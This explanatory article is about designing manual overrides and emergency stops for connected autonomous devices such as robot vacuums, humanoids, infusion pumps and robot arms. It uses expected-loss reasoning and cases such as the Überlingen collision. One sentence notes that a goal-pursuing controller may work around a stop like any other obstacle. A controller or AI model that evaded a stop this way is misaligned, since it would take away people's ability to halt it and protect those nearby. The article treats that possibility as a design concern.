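# Manual overrides for autonomous connected devices: how to design them and when a person should be able to stop the machine

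## What a manual override is and what network connection changes

A manual override is any means by which a person stops an automatic device, vetoes its action or takes over its control. Examples include the red button on a factory press, the handle that opens a train door by hand and the "off" position on a thermostat. Overrides have become harder to design because many everyday machines now act without anyone asking for each action and take some of their instructions over a network. Thermostats, door locks, beds, buses, vacuum cleaners and cars all come in versions that do both.

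*Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an Internet of Things (IoT) device as local equipment with at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. This definition includes a doorbell camera, which only monitors its surroundings. Overrides matter most for devices that also move, heat, lock or dispense something, and whose software controls when they do so.

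### The control loop

Such a device works in a cycle, which NIST's glossary entry *Control Loop* describes. Sensors measure some aspect of the world and send the measurement to a controller. The controller interprets it, uses a set point (the value it aims for) to work out a command, and sends the command to the actuators. Conditions then change, the sensors measure the new state, and the cycle repeats.

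The controller is the hardware and software that decides what the device does. The actuator is the part that acts on the world, such as a motor, valve, heater or lock bolt. The range of possible harm is wide. *Considerations for Managing Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks* (Boeckl, Fagan and colleagues, 2019) gives heating coils, electronic door locks, robotic arms and the delivery of electric shocks to the heart as examples of how connected devices can act on the physical world.

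A little notation helps later on. Let *y* be the measurement, *r* the set point and *u* the command to the actuator. The controller is then a rule *C* that turns the first two into the third:

*u* = *C*(*r*, *y*)

In a thermostat, *r* might be 20°C and *y* the room temperature. The rule might be to switch the heating on when *y* falls below 19.5°C and off when it rises above 20.5°C.

The same scheme fits a household robot. The Saros Z70 is a robot vacuum cleaner with a mechanical arm that unfolds from a compartment in its body. According to the manual from its maker, Roborock, it has a bumper, a camera in the gripper, and sensors for walls, carpets and drops such as stairs. Its actuators include wheels, brushes, mops, a powered hatch and the arm, which can lift up to 0.3 kg. Here *r* is a set of instructions about which rooms to clean, which objects the arm may move and where to put them.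 No one tells the robot to pick up each individual object. At the product's launch, Roborock explained that during a first round of cleaning the robot marks the objects it can lift, then returns to them and cleans the spots it missed.

Most devices run several control loops at once, at different speeds. Microsoft's *IoT measure and control loops*, a guide for engineers, describes a basic loop that runs inside the device or close to it, with a cycle that may last only a few milliseconds. Slower loops for analysis and management can surround it and cover a much larger system. A robot vacuum needs the fast loop to avoid falling down the stairs, but it can wait for a reply from a server before choosing which room to clean next.

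Robots that run on general AI models divide the work in a similar way. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot tidying an unfamiliar kitchen. GPT Astra, a general-purpose model that handles images and text, chose among ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. Each skill returned its outcome to the model, which could then revise its next choice. Models of this size normally run in data centres, so the decision and the movement may take place in different buildings. Interrupting the model might not stop a skill already under way.

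### Five kinds of override

An override intervenes somewhere in the loop, and what keeps running afterwards depends on where.

| Kind of override | What the person changes | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoing one action | Cancels a single command *u* | The whole loop, which may produce the same command again |
| Changing a setting | Alters *r*, or the limits on *u* | The whole loop, with a new aim or narrower limits |
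| Pausing | Holds *u* at "no movement" for a time | Sensors, controller, network link and memory of the task |
| Stopping outright | Keeps *u* from driving the actuator until someone resets or restarts the device | Often the electronics; nothing, if the stop removes all power |
| Taking over control | Supplies *u* in place of the controller | Sensors, actuators and the fast loops that carry out each command |

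The simplest veto on the Saros Z70 is physical. Roborock's support page *How can we help?* explains that the company limits the force of the grip and that a person can push the gripper apart to take an object back. Someone who sees the robot carrying off a hearing aid can therefore retrieve it. The veto works only if that person is in the room and notices, and because it does not change *r*, the controller may well select the hearing aid again on the next run.

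A setting still applies when nobody is watching. The arm on Roborock's robot vacuum comes switched off, and owners activate it in the app, where they choose which objects it may handle and where to put them. They can also disable only the arm, which then stays in its compartment while the robot continues vacuuming. But a setting requires someone to foresee the problem. Boeckl and colleagues also caution that a connected device's software may reconfigure itself after a power failure or a lost connection, which could undo the setting.

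One press of a button on the robot's body pauses it. This is convenient but not safe enough for some purposes, because another press, or possibly a command from the app, can restart the robot while someone has a hand under the brushes. Roborock therefore tells owners to switch the robot off, with the arm retracted and the plug out of the wall, before they clean or service it.

When the arm of Roborock's robot is out, the emergency stop button halts the whole machine immediately. A status light then flashes slowly, so at least some of the electronics still have power, and the owner resets the arm by holding down two buttons. Switching the robot off requires a separate long press on the power button, which does not work while the robot is charging. At launch, Roborock advertised "immediate shutdown in any scenario", but the manual gives the button its emergency function only when the arm has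 left its compartment. Anyone judging an override needs to know what the button does in each state of the machine, because its function can change from one state to another.

Taking over control is the most demanding of the five. Android Authority, a technology news site, reported that the owner can steer the arm manually through the app. The motors, sensors and joint-control software keep working as before, but the person chooses the movements. That person needs a good view of the scene and enough time to act, and can do damage that the automatic controller would have avoided. When they let go, someone or something has to decide whether the automatic controller resumes.

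### What a network connection changes

In an older appliance, the controller sat inside the casing, a wire ran from the button to the controller or the motor, and only someone at the machine could press the button. A network connection can change all three. Boeckl and colleagues observe that it often gives remote access to physical systems that people could previously reach only in person.

First, the controller may be far away. Cheap devices often lack the computing power to process their sensor data, so they send it to a server. If the server or the connection fails, the device loses part of its controller, and any override that travels the same route fails too. A cloud outage left some smart beds stuck in this way. Local control avoids this problem. When iRobot, which makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025, Liebergall (2025) passed on the reassurance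 in *Roomba bites the dust* that the robots should still work, though without the app or the cloud, even if the company's buyer eventually broke it up.

Such a loss would affect the five kinds of override unevenly. If a Saros Z70 lost its app, the buttons on its body should still pause, stop and switch off the robot and disable its arm. The owner would lose the finer controls, such as the list of permitted objects and manual steering of the arm.

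Second, the button may exist only on a phone. Fagan and colleagues note that a device with no room for a suitable interface often depends on a companion app. They describe four common components of a connected product: the device, a gateway or hub that passes data between networks, the companion app, and a "backend", meaning a remote service such as a cloud server. They count a component as part of the product if removing or disconnecting it would break the product's functionality. The same test works for an override. If a stop fails when the phone's battery is flat, the router is down or the maker's server is offline, then the phone, router and server are all parts of the stop, and an assessment of its reliability has to include them.

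Third, several parties can send commands. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes a humanoid home robot that works autonomously by default, using a computer in its body. People can speak to it, and the owner can manage its chores from an app or pilot it from anywhere with a virtual reality headset. For tasks it does not know, a 1X employee can supervise it remotely at scheduled times. A person standing next to the robot may be unable to tell whose instructions it is following.

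That person may also have no account and no app. Fagan and colleagues' list of the parties to a connected product includes people who never chose to use it, including anyone "involved in an actuation". A visitor whose sleeve is caught in a gripper fits this description, as does a guest behind an automatic door lock. If the only stop button is on the owner's phone, bystanders like these may need it most urgently and be least able to use it.

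Finally, a single credential or command can reach a whole fleet. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer a new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a video game controller. Using an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the security token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted the same token as proof of ownership for nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries. Azdoufal could access their cameras and microphones and draw floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. The OECD's incident summary, *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), reports that the flaw also allowed unauthorized remote control until DJI issued a fix.

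The ability to control a whole fleet remotely has legitimate uses. A maker that discovers a fire risk in a battery can halt every affected machine within minutes, whereas a postal recall would take weeks. The same channel would let an intruder, or an employee who makes a mistake, halt them all just as fast.

### Two opposite complaints

Most complaints about overrides on connected devices fall into one of two groups. In the first, the owner cannot get the device to do what they want. This happened to households in Colorado when their electricity company locked their thermostats in hot weather. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* describes a stranger case. An engineer named Harishankar noticed that an iLife A11 vacuum cleaner was constantly sending data to its manufacturer, and blocked the servers that received it. The vacuum worked for a while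 and then would not start. Technicians at the service centre reset its software, connected it to an open network and found nothing wrong, but each time they returned it, it failed again within days.

Harishankar eventually took the vacuum apart and found a shutdown command in its logs, timestamped at the moment it failed. When he reversed the command, the vacuum worked again. This is his account, and Tom's Hardware printed no reply from iLife. He could not tell whether a person or an automatic system had sent the command. A manufacturer might have a defensible reason to disable a robot it can no longer monitor, such as fear of liability for injuries. But Harishankar received no explanation and had no ordinary way to reverse the decision.

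The second group of complaints concerns devices that are too easy to override, either by the wrong person or at the wrong moment. The Romo robots accepted a stranger as their owner. A driverless car could halt on a railway crossing because a passenger leaned on a button. The passenger has every right to stop the car, but stopping there is more dangerous than driving on.

The iLife case belongs partly to both groups. The vacuum was unresponsive to its owner because it had obeyed a command sent from elsewhere. Whether a device yields too little or too much depends on who is trying to control it and how much control they are entitled to.

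When the override is a stop, engineers can count two kinds of failure. A missed stop is one that someone or something demanded but that did not happen. A false stop is one that happened unnecessarily, because of a fault or a person's mistake. An extra button, phone app or remote command gives people another chance to prevent a missed stop. It also adds another part that can fail, another control that someone can press by accident and, if it uses the network, another way in for an attacker. Some designs reduce both kinds of failure, but adding more ways to stop the device does not do so by itself.

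### The order of decisions

For that reason, the design of an override starts with deciding whether people should be able to stop the device at all, and which of its actions the stop should cover. The answers differ for a vacuum cleaner and an implant that restarts the heart. The designer must then decide what the device does when it stops. The Saros Z70 can freeze with its arm in the air and do little harm, but a car in a traffic lane needs a safer response. Engineers can then build the path from the button to the actuator, choose which parts of it may depend on a network, and estimate how many missed stops and false stops it will produce.

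The device needs a rule for when a human command conflicts with an automatic one. Its maker has to decide who may use the override, including visitors and others without an account, and protect any remote version against intruders and misuse. The person with the authority must also be able to notice the problem, understand it and respond before the harm occurs. Controllers that plan or learn add another difficulty, because a controller that pursues a goal may work around a stop as it would any other obstacle.

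## Deciding whether people should be able to stop the device

An override prevents some harm and causes some, so the decision to provide one depends on which is larger. A designer can estimate the two with an expected-loss calculation, which multiplies the size of each possible loss by its probability.

### The expected-loss test

Divide the device's working life into occasions, such as trips, cleaning runs or doses. An override is worth having if

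*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *C* + *m*

The left side is the loss that the override prevents on an average occasion, and the right side is what the override costs. The table defines the terms and gives invented values for a connected bakery oven that runs each batch automatically.

| Term | Meaning | Bakery oven |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the device acts harmfully | 0.0001: one batch in 10,000 overheats and starts a fire |
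| *d* | Chance that a person then stops it in time | 0.5 by day, 0.02 by night |
| *L* | Loss that a timely stop averts | €100,000 |
| *q* | Chance of a false stop on a harmless occasion | 0.001 |
| *C* | Cost of a false stop | €500 for a spoiled batch |
| *m* | Cost per occasion of providing and securing the override | 0 |

By day, staff work near the oven and would catch half of the dangerous batches. The override then prevents an expected loss of 0.0001 × 0.5 × €100,000 = €5 per batch. False stops cost 0.9999 × 0.001 × €500, or about €0.50 per batch, which is a tenth of the benefit.

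At night the bakery is empty, and the only stop control is a button in an app on the sleeping baker's phone. The chance of a timely stop, *d*, falls to 0.02 and the benefit to €0.20. An accidental tap can still spoil a batch, so the cost stays at €0.50 and the button is no longer worth including. The break-even point is *d* = 0.05, so the designer needs only a rough idea of whether someone would catch more than one dangerous batch in 20.

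Setting *m* to zero makes the override look better than it is. The margin is €4.50 per batch during the day, so a bakery that bakes 2,000 batches a year could justify spending up to €9,000 a year on the override. A remote stop uses up more of that margin than a button on the oven door, because someone has to keep its software secure for as long as the oven is in service. Any stops that an attacker triggers despite that work count towards *q*.

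The hardest term to estimate is usually *p*, because serious harm is rare. It takes about 30,000 batches without a fire to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. It makes sense to run the test with a high and a low value of *p* and see whether the answer changes.

The designer makes this comparison once, before the device is sold. In game models of deference, discussed later alongside planning and learning controllers, the controller itself makes a similar comparison when it chooses whether to defer.

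### When almost every stop is needless

Judging an override by how many of its uses turned out to be justified, as people often do, can be badly misleading. Suppose a worker stops the oven whenever something smells wrong. The worker stops 90% of dangerous batches but also 1% of harmless ones, which is ten times the rate of false stops in the table.

In a million batches, 100 are dangerous and the worker stops 90 of them. The worker also stops 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless batches. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that any particular stop was necessary:

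*P*(danger | stop) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0089

So more than 99% of the stops are needless. But when the worker smells something wrong, letting the oven run has an expected cost of 0.0089 × €100,000, or about €892, while stopping it has an expected cost of 0.9911 × €500, or about €496. Over the million batches, the worker prevents €9 million of fire damage and wastes about €5 million of bread.

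More generally, stopping is right when the chance of danger exceeds *C* / (*L* + *C*). For the oven, this threshold is 500 / 100,500, or about one real danger in 200 stops.

This result assumes that every stop comes in time. If only half of them did, the saving would drop to €4.5 million, and stopping would lose money. The result also assumes that the worker stays just as alert after throwing away 111 good batches for each fire prevented. Many people would start to hesitate before stopping the device, and many employers would tell them to.

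### What makes an override worth having

*L* is higher when the harm is irreversible. If a device could start a fire or crush someone's hand, even a modest chance of stopping it in time is valuable. A thermostat that overheats a room for an hour causes only discomfort, which ends once someone corrects the temperature.

*d* is higher when harm develops slowly. A leaking valve may take hours to ruin a floor, while a robotic arm can strike someone in a fraction of a second. People can't stop harm that happens faster than they can respond, and a later section covers human response times.

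A person who sees what the sensors miss raises *d* and lowers *q*. *Benefits of manual control*, a short note from 2017, argues that operators need to intervene only because designers can't list every exceptional situation and specify the right behaviour for each. Operators must therefore be able to override the automatic procedure, especially in an emergency. This is a good reason to think that *p* is never zero, but a weaker reason to trust the operator, who may find the unforeseen situation just as unfamiliar as the designers would have.

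A stop control is also easier to justify if the device has a safe state to go to. A vacuum cleaner can stop anywhere and at worst be in the way, but a ventilator has to keep running to give the patient air. If a device has no safe state, a narrower override, such as a veto on one action or a change of setting, may still pass the test.

The case for letting people stop a device is weaker when the hazard is fast. An airbag inflates before a driver could judge whether it should, so *d* is practically zero and only mistaken stops remain. Letting people decide in advance can still work. For example, some cars let the owner switch off the passenger airbag before fitting a child seat.

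Poor information also counts against letting people stop the device. Someone who watches a robot through a narrow camera view will miss real dangers and see false ones, which lowers *d* and raises *q*.

Harm to third parties is harder to account for because the test adds up everyone's losses, while the person at the button may care mostly about their own. An alcohol interlock, for example, prevents a car from starting when the driver has been drinking. The driver has the strongest wish to override it, but pedestrians would bear much of the risk, so *C* has to include their injuries. Counting harm to third parties can also favour an override. If a delivery robot is rolling towards a toddler, a stop button that any passer-by can press protects someone who never agreed to the robot's presence.

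### The Überlingen collision

The strongest evidence against relying on human judgement comes from a case in which the hazard developed quickly and the people involved had poor information. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at about 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Both carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and issues spoken instructions when a collision threatens. The two units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Pilots carry out the manoeuvre by hand, so they can refuse it.

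BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal air accident investigators, reconstructs the collision. Forty-three seconds before impact, an air traffic controller in Zurich instructed the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as they began descending, their TCAS issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing crew complied. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, even after their TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

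Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in simulations that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. BFU concluded that the air traffic controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Instead, one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

The people involved knew less than they thought. The air traffic controller could not know what instructions TCAS had issued. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. He told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right when it was to their left. He also missed the Boeing crew's radio message that they were descending. The BFU agrees that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but says a pilot has "no better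 basis" for it than TCAS can provide.

People had been in a much better position to help two minutes before the collision. An automatic alert had shown the conflict to air traffic controllers in Karlsruhe, who tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but couldn't get through because technicians there had switched off the direct phone lines during maintenance. The same work had disabled a visual alert on the Zurich screens, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving ample time for a simple instruction. Human intervention could have been very valuable then, but it was dangerous once TCAS was active and only about 35 seconds were left.

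BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS even when an air traffic controller instructs otherwise, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. It kept an exception for cases where obeying would endanger the aircraft, which would leave pilots with a much narrower veto.

One accident isn't enough to estimate *q*, because investigators rarely write long reports about cases where a crew ignores an instruction and nothing happens. The Tupolev crew were also following the guidance they had. Their flight manual put instructions from air traffic control first, and the international procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The automation could have been better too. Engineers had already developed a modification to TCAS that would have reversed the instructions partway through. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, this would have separated the aircraft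 if the Boeing crew had followed the new instruction.

### Dose limits on infusion pumps

Hospitals provide evidence on a much larger scale. An infusion pump delivers fluid or medicine to a patient, often into a vein, at a rate a nurse programs. A "smart" pump compares the nurse's entry with limits the hospital has set for each drug. Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman (2020), in *Making Healthcare Safer III*, distinguish soft limits, which produce a warning that staff can override, from hard limits, which block the infusion until someone reprograms the pump.

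In this test, the block is the automatic action that someone may need to veto. The block does harm when it withholds a dose the patient needs, and a mistaken override does harm by delivering an overdose. When a dose is slightly above the usual range, the block will often be wrong, because patients differ, and an overdose would often be mild. When a dose is 20 times the maximum, the nurse has almost certainly made a typing error, and *C* may be the patient's death. The test therefore supports a soft limit near the normal range and a hard limit well beyond it.

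Staff override most soft-limit warnings on smart infusion pumps. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions, with data from 2014 to 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit warnings and 97.8% of warnings about a sudden large change in rate. All the paper's authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. In a neonatal intensive care unit, staff overrode 79% of warnings about doses above the soft maximum (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019, *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*).

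These rates could mean that staff ignore good warnings or that the warnings are poor. Finding out would require comparing each override with the patient's condition, which neither study did. Souza and colleagues had only aggregate data, without clinical details, so they could not judge how many overrides were appropriate. Research on the warnings that doctors see when they prescribe drugs supports the second explanation. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* cites override rates of up to 96% and names a lack of clinical relevance as a common reason.

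A high override rate isn't enough reason to reject a soft limit, for the same reason that needless stops weren't enough to reject the worker at the oven. Dismissing a warning takes little time, and in Souza and colleagues' data, staff changed the entry after 80,647 soft-limit warnings. Nobody knows how many of those entries would have harmed a patient. The bigger worry is that a nurse who has dismissed hundreds of warnings for one baby may not read the next one carefully. In Melton and colleagues' unit, a single patient accounted for 75% of one month's warnings.

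Users reach hard limits far less often. Over three years and about 370,000 infusion starts, the neonatal pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some of them at 7 to 29 times the permitted dose. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of these blocks by hand and found that 15 were true discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have been running the pump fast to fill its tubing before treatment, a step that took an hour at the normal rate. The sample is small, but it suggests that some hard limits obstruct people who know what they are doing.

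*Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) studied five hospitals that added hard limits for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The share of effective alerts rose from 23.0% to 37.3%. The average excess over the soft limit fell from 188% to 95%, so the errors that got through were smaller. Part of the rise in effective alerts may be automatic, since a hard limit prevents staff from proceeding with the original entry. Similarly, Souza and colleagues attribute 68% of "good catches" to hard limits, but they define every hard-limit alert as a catch.

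Limits of either kind can catch an implausible dose, but they miss many other errors, such as a plausible dose of the wrong drug. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes an earlier hospital survey that found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. The surveyors estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

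Staff can also avoid the limits by running a pump in its basic mode. They did so for 13% of infusion starts in Melton and colleagues' unit, partly because the drug library didn't list many of the fluids they used. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* reports a case in which departments outside intensive care bypassed the library 34% of the time, and the hospital responded by relaxing limits that were too strict. Anyone who removes an override should consider that people who need to get past a block may find an unapproved way that has no checks.

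### Automatic fault handling as an alternative

A device, or the hub that connects it to others, can sometimes detect a fault and deal with it without human help. In *IoTRepair*, Norris, Celik and colleagues (2022) present a system that does this for homes with many connected devices. They argue that alerting the user is too slow and uncertain, because the user may be away, miss the alert, or not know the devices well enough to respond correctly.

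IoTRepair relies on separate software to identify the faulty device. It then blocks that device's readings and any commands to it, and works through a list of remedies. It can switch to a duplicate device, try the command again, restart the device, or roll the home's devices back to a state it recorded earlier, and it notifies the user last.

Rollback can use one sensor to correct for another. Suppose a presence sensor sticks at "home", so the front door stays unlocked. IoTRepair ignores that sensor and searches its records for times when the motion sensor detected no movement, as it does now. If the door was usually locked at those times, IoTRepair locks it.

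The results are promising but depend on a generous assumption. Norris, Celik and colleagues tested the system in simulation for *IOTREPAIR*, the 2020 conference version. It reduced incorrect device states by 63.51% compared with having no fault handler, assuming that every fault was identified instantly and correctly. For the 2022 version, they built a physical model of a smart home with 17 devices and 11 control apps. Each remedy took less than 100 milliseconds once the fault was identified, not counting communication delays, which averaged 1.23 seconds.

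A device that goes completely dead may show up within seconds, but identifying other faults can take far longer. Norris and colleagues note that one of the fastest methods for finding faults in general needs at least ten minutes. A person in the room could well be quicker.

In two of the 20 fault scenarios, IoTRepair also wrongly changed devices unrelated to the fault. For instance, when a door lock lost power, IoTRepair sounded the alarm as intended but also closed the water valve and a window. A comparison between an automatic handler and a manual override should therefore include the automatic handler's false stops too.

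A human stop adds less when the device already has a good handler. If the bakery fits a handler that prevents 90% of dangerous batches, the daytime benefit of the stop button falls from €5 to €0.50 per batch, which only just covers the cost of false stops. If the handler prevented 63.51% of them, the figure from the simulation, the benefit would be about €1.80 and the button would still be worth having. The simulation figure is only a rough guide, because an incorrect device state is not the same as a fire. The calculation also assumes that staff are equally good at catching the dangers the handler prevents and those it misses. They may be better at catching the ones it misses, if people can see those dangers and sensors can't.

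Some of the remaining problems involve no fault, so a fault handler has nothing to detect. A robot vacuum that tidies away a hearing aid, for example, is working as designed. Others are faults that go unnoticed because the platform doesn't check for them. None of the eight IoT platforms that Norris and colleagues examined detected devices that kept responding but gave wrong readings.

In one of Norris and colleagues' scenarios, the presence, smoke and temperature sensors all lost power at once. IoTRepair locked the door and sounded the alarm because its configuration defined those as the safe states. They counted this as a success, but acknowledge that it would have been a failure if the correct states had been the reverse. Someone in the hallway could tell whether the house was on fire, and if it was, they would need to open the door.

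## Choosing what the device does when it is stopped

A safe state is the condition in which a stopped device does the least harm in its present situation. The safe state for the front door in Norris and colleagues' test home would be locked on an ordinary night and unlocked during a fire, so no fixed setting could suit both.

Switching off is usually the safe choice for a saw, a heater or a robot vacuum on a flat floor, because the danger comes from energy that the actuators supply. It is the wrong choice when an actuator is preventing an accident, as an electromagnet does when it keeps a steel plate from falling. Switching off also doesn't remove energy the machine has already stored, such as the heat in an oven. Standing still with the power on can be just as bad, as when robotaxis stopped in traffic during a blackout.

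### Finding the safe state

The designer starts by listing the situations in which a stop could arrive, including those where a sensor or the network has already failed. For each one, the designer works out which states the device could still reach and picks the least harmful. If *R*(*s*) is the set of states within reach in situation *s*, and *H*(*x*, *s*) is the expected harm of moving to state *x* and staying there, then

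safe state in *s* = the *x* in *R*(*s*) with the smallest *H*(*x*, *s*)

The designer then has to check that the stop really leads there, by triggering it in each situation and watching what the device does.

Sometimes the device doesn't have enough data to determine which situation it is in. Suppose that leaving a front door unlocked overnight costs €5 in expected burglary losses, and that a locked door during a fire costs €500,000 in expected harm to the people inside. By the same reasoning as for the bakery oven, the lock should open if the chance of a fire exceeds about one in 100,000. When the smoke sensor has just lost power along with two others, as in Norris and colleagues' test, the chance could easily be above that threshold.

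A door lock can avoid the choice between keeping burglars out and letting residents leave if a handle on the inside always opens the door. A mechanical change like this is worth looking for before anyone writes software to choose between two bad states.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. The current edition dates from 2016 and was amended in 2021, and IEC (2026) still refers to it in a newer standard on emergency stop buttons. Engineers from four equipment suppliers explain the categories in Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*.

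| Category | What the stop does | Power to the actuators afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removes power at once, so the machine coasts to a halt | Off | Pulling the plug |
| 1 | Slows the machine under control, then removes power | Off | A motor drive that brakes the motor before cutting its output |
| 2 | Slows the machine under control and keeps the power on | On | An ordinary pause in production |

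Category 0 seems the safest but can be the slowest. The time a rotating part takes to stop is

*t* = *I* × *ω* / *τ*

where *I* is its moment of inertia, *ω* its speed of rotation and *τ* the torque slowing it. Take a flywheel with an inertia of 5 kg·m² turning at 150 radians per second, or about 1,430 revolutions per minute. If only 2 N·m of friction slows it, it will spin for 375 seconds, more than six minutes, after someone cuts the power. If the motor brakes it with a total torque of 100 N·m, it stops in 7.5 seconds.

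The drawback of category 1 is that the motor, its drive and the power supply all have to work for those 7.5 seconds. Drives can limit this risk with a timer. In the version Mitsubishi Electric's engineer describes for Control Design, the drive starts to slow the motor and, after a set delay, shuts off the current that produces torque.

Category 2 resembles the pause button on a robot vacuum and carries the same risk of an unintended restart.

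### What an emergency stop has to do

An emergency stop is a stop started by a single human action to avert or reduce a danger. The main international standard for emergency stops, *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), allows stop categories 0 and 1, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment. Category 2 is unsuitable, according to Control Design, because the power stays on and the machine can restart without any further step.

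Under ISO 13850, whoever presses the emergency stop button should not have to consider what will happen as a result. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve go into a roller has no time to wonder whether stopping the machine will drop the load overhead, so the designer has to settle that in advance. By this criterion, a button that halts a driverless car on a railway crossing is badly designed, however quickly it works.

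The stop must also leave other protection intact, including fire suppression and the means of releasing a trapped person. Some equipment, such as brakes or the magnetic chuck that grips a workpiece, may therefore need to keep running. A stop button normally covers the whole machine, but ISO 13850 allows it to cover less when stopping every linked machine would create new hazards. In a connected home, that would be a reason not to let a cleaning robot's stop button turn off the freezer.

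ISO 13850 exempts hand-held machines and machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce. The second exemption makes sense because an extra button is useful only if it does something the normal stop can't. The European Commission's guide to the 2006 Machinery Directive gives the example of a machine that would become unstable or break up if it stopped much faster than normal. People still need a way to stop such a machine, so its normal stop control must be easy to identify, see and reach, even for people who don't know the machine.

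An emergency stop can only supplement other protection, because it does nothing until someone notices the danger, reaches the button and presses it. In the expected-loss test, its benefit is proportional to *d*, the chance of a timely stop. A fixed guard over a blade works whether or not anyone is watching, and a manufacturer who replaced it with a stop button would make that protection depend on human attention.

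Resetting the stop must not restart the machine, because the person who pressed the button may still have a hand inside, and someone else may release the button without knowing why it was pressed. ISO 13850 therefore requires the stop to last until a person deliberately resets it. The reset only permits a restart, which needs a separate command. A connected device should also discard any commands that queued on a server during the stop, because the first one to arrive after the reset could start the machine.

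### A robot arm holding a load

Cutting all power to a robot arm could let its joints sag and its gripper open. The least harmful state is usually for the arm to stay still and keep its grip. When the power fails, springs can apply brakes that hold the joints, and a gripper that needs power to open will keep hold of the load. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), does not allow any piece that a machine is holding to fall when the power supply or network connection fails.

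Stopping too abruptly can also make the arm drop its load. Suppose it is moving a 10 kg casting sideways at 2 m/s, and the gripper can resist a total force of 150 N. Stopping in 0.05 seconds takes a force of 10 × 2 / 0.05 = 400 N, so the casting flies out. Stopping in 0.4 seconds takes only 50 N, which combines with the casting's weight of 98 N to make about 110 N, so the gripper holds. But the arm travels 40 cm before it stops, instead of 5 cm. A category 1 stop suits this arm if people stay more than 40 cm from its path. Otherwise, the arm should carry heavy loads more slowly.

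If the arm has pinned someone against a table, holding still keeps the person trapped. They need the arm to back away or a colleague to release its brakes by hand. ISO 13850 permits an emergency stop to start a reversing movement where this reduces harm. But reversing blindly could crush somebody on the other side, so a hand-operated brake release is often better.

### A two-legged robot

A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints. *Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article from the robot safety company FORT Robotics, warns that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid will cause a fall that could be worse than the original danger. FORT has a commercial interest in the problem, but the physics is simple. If a robot 1.7 m tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s (√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7)). A real robot's knees would buckle and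 change the fall, but 60 kg of machinery could still land on anyone next to it.

It can't freeze in mid-stride either. A common simplified model treats a walking robot as an inverted pendulum. To come to rest, the robot has to put its foot ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of

*v* × √(*h* / *g*)

where *v* is its speed, *h* the height of its centre of mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s, with its centre of mass 0.9 m up, the robot needs to step about 30 cm ahead. The safe way to stop is to take another step or two, crouch or sit, and only then cut the power. That is a category 1 stop, but a long one, and it needs a clear patch of floor.

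A humanoid robot's arms can stop before its legs do. If it is squeezing someone's wrist, its arms can go limp at once while its legs keep balancing. On a staircase, where the robot has no room to sit down, the least harmful option may be to stand still under power until someone can support it. This is effectively a category 2 stop, which the usual rules don't accept as an emergency stop.

Makers of legged robots have looked for compromises. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, the button on the back of its four-legged RBQ robot puts all the joints into "High Damping". The joints then resist outside forces but no longer accept commands, so the robot should sink instead of collapsing. The company tells users to allow about 1 m for safety-related stops on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors. A two-legged robot has a higher centre of mass and a smaller base,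 so damping alone would probably protect bystanders less well.

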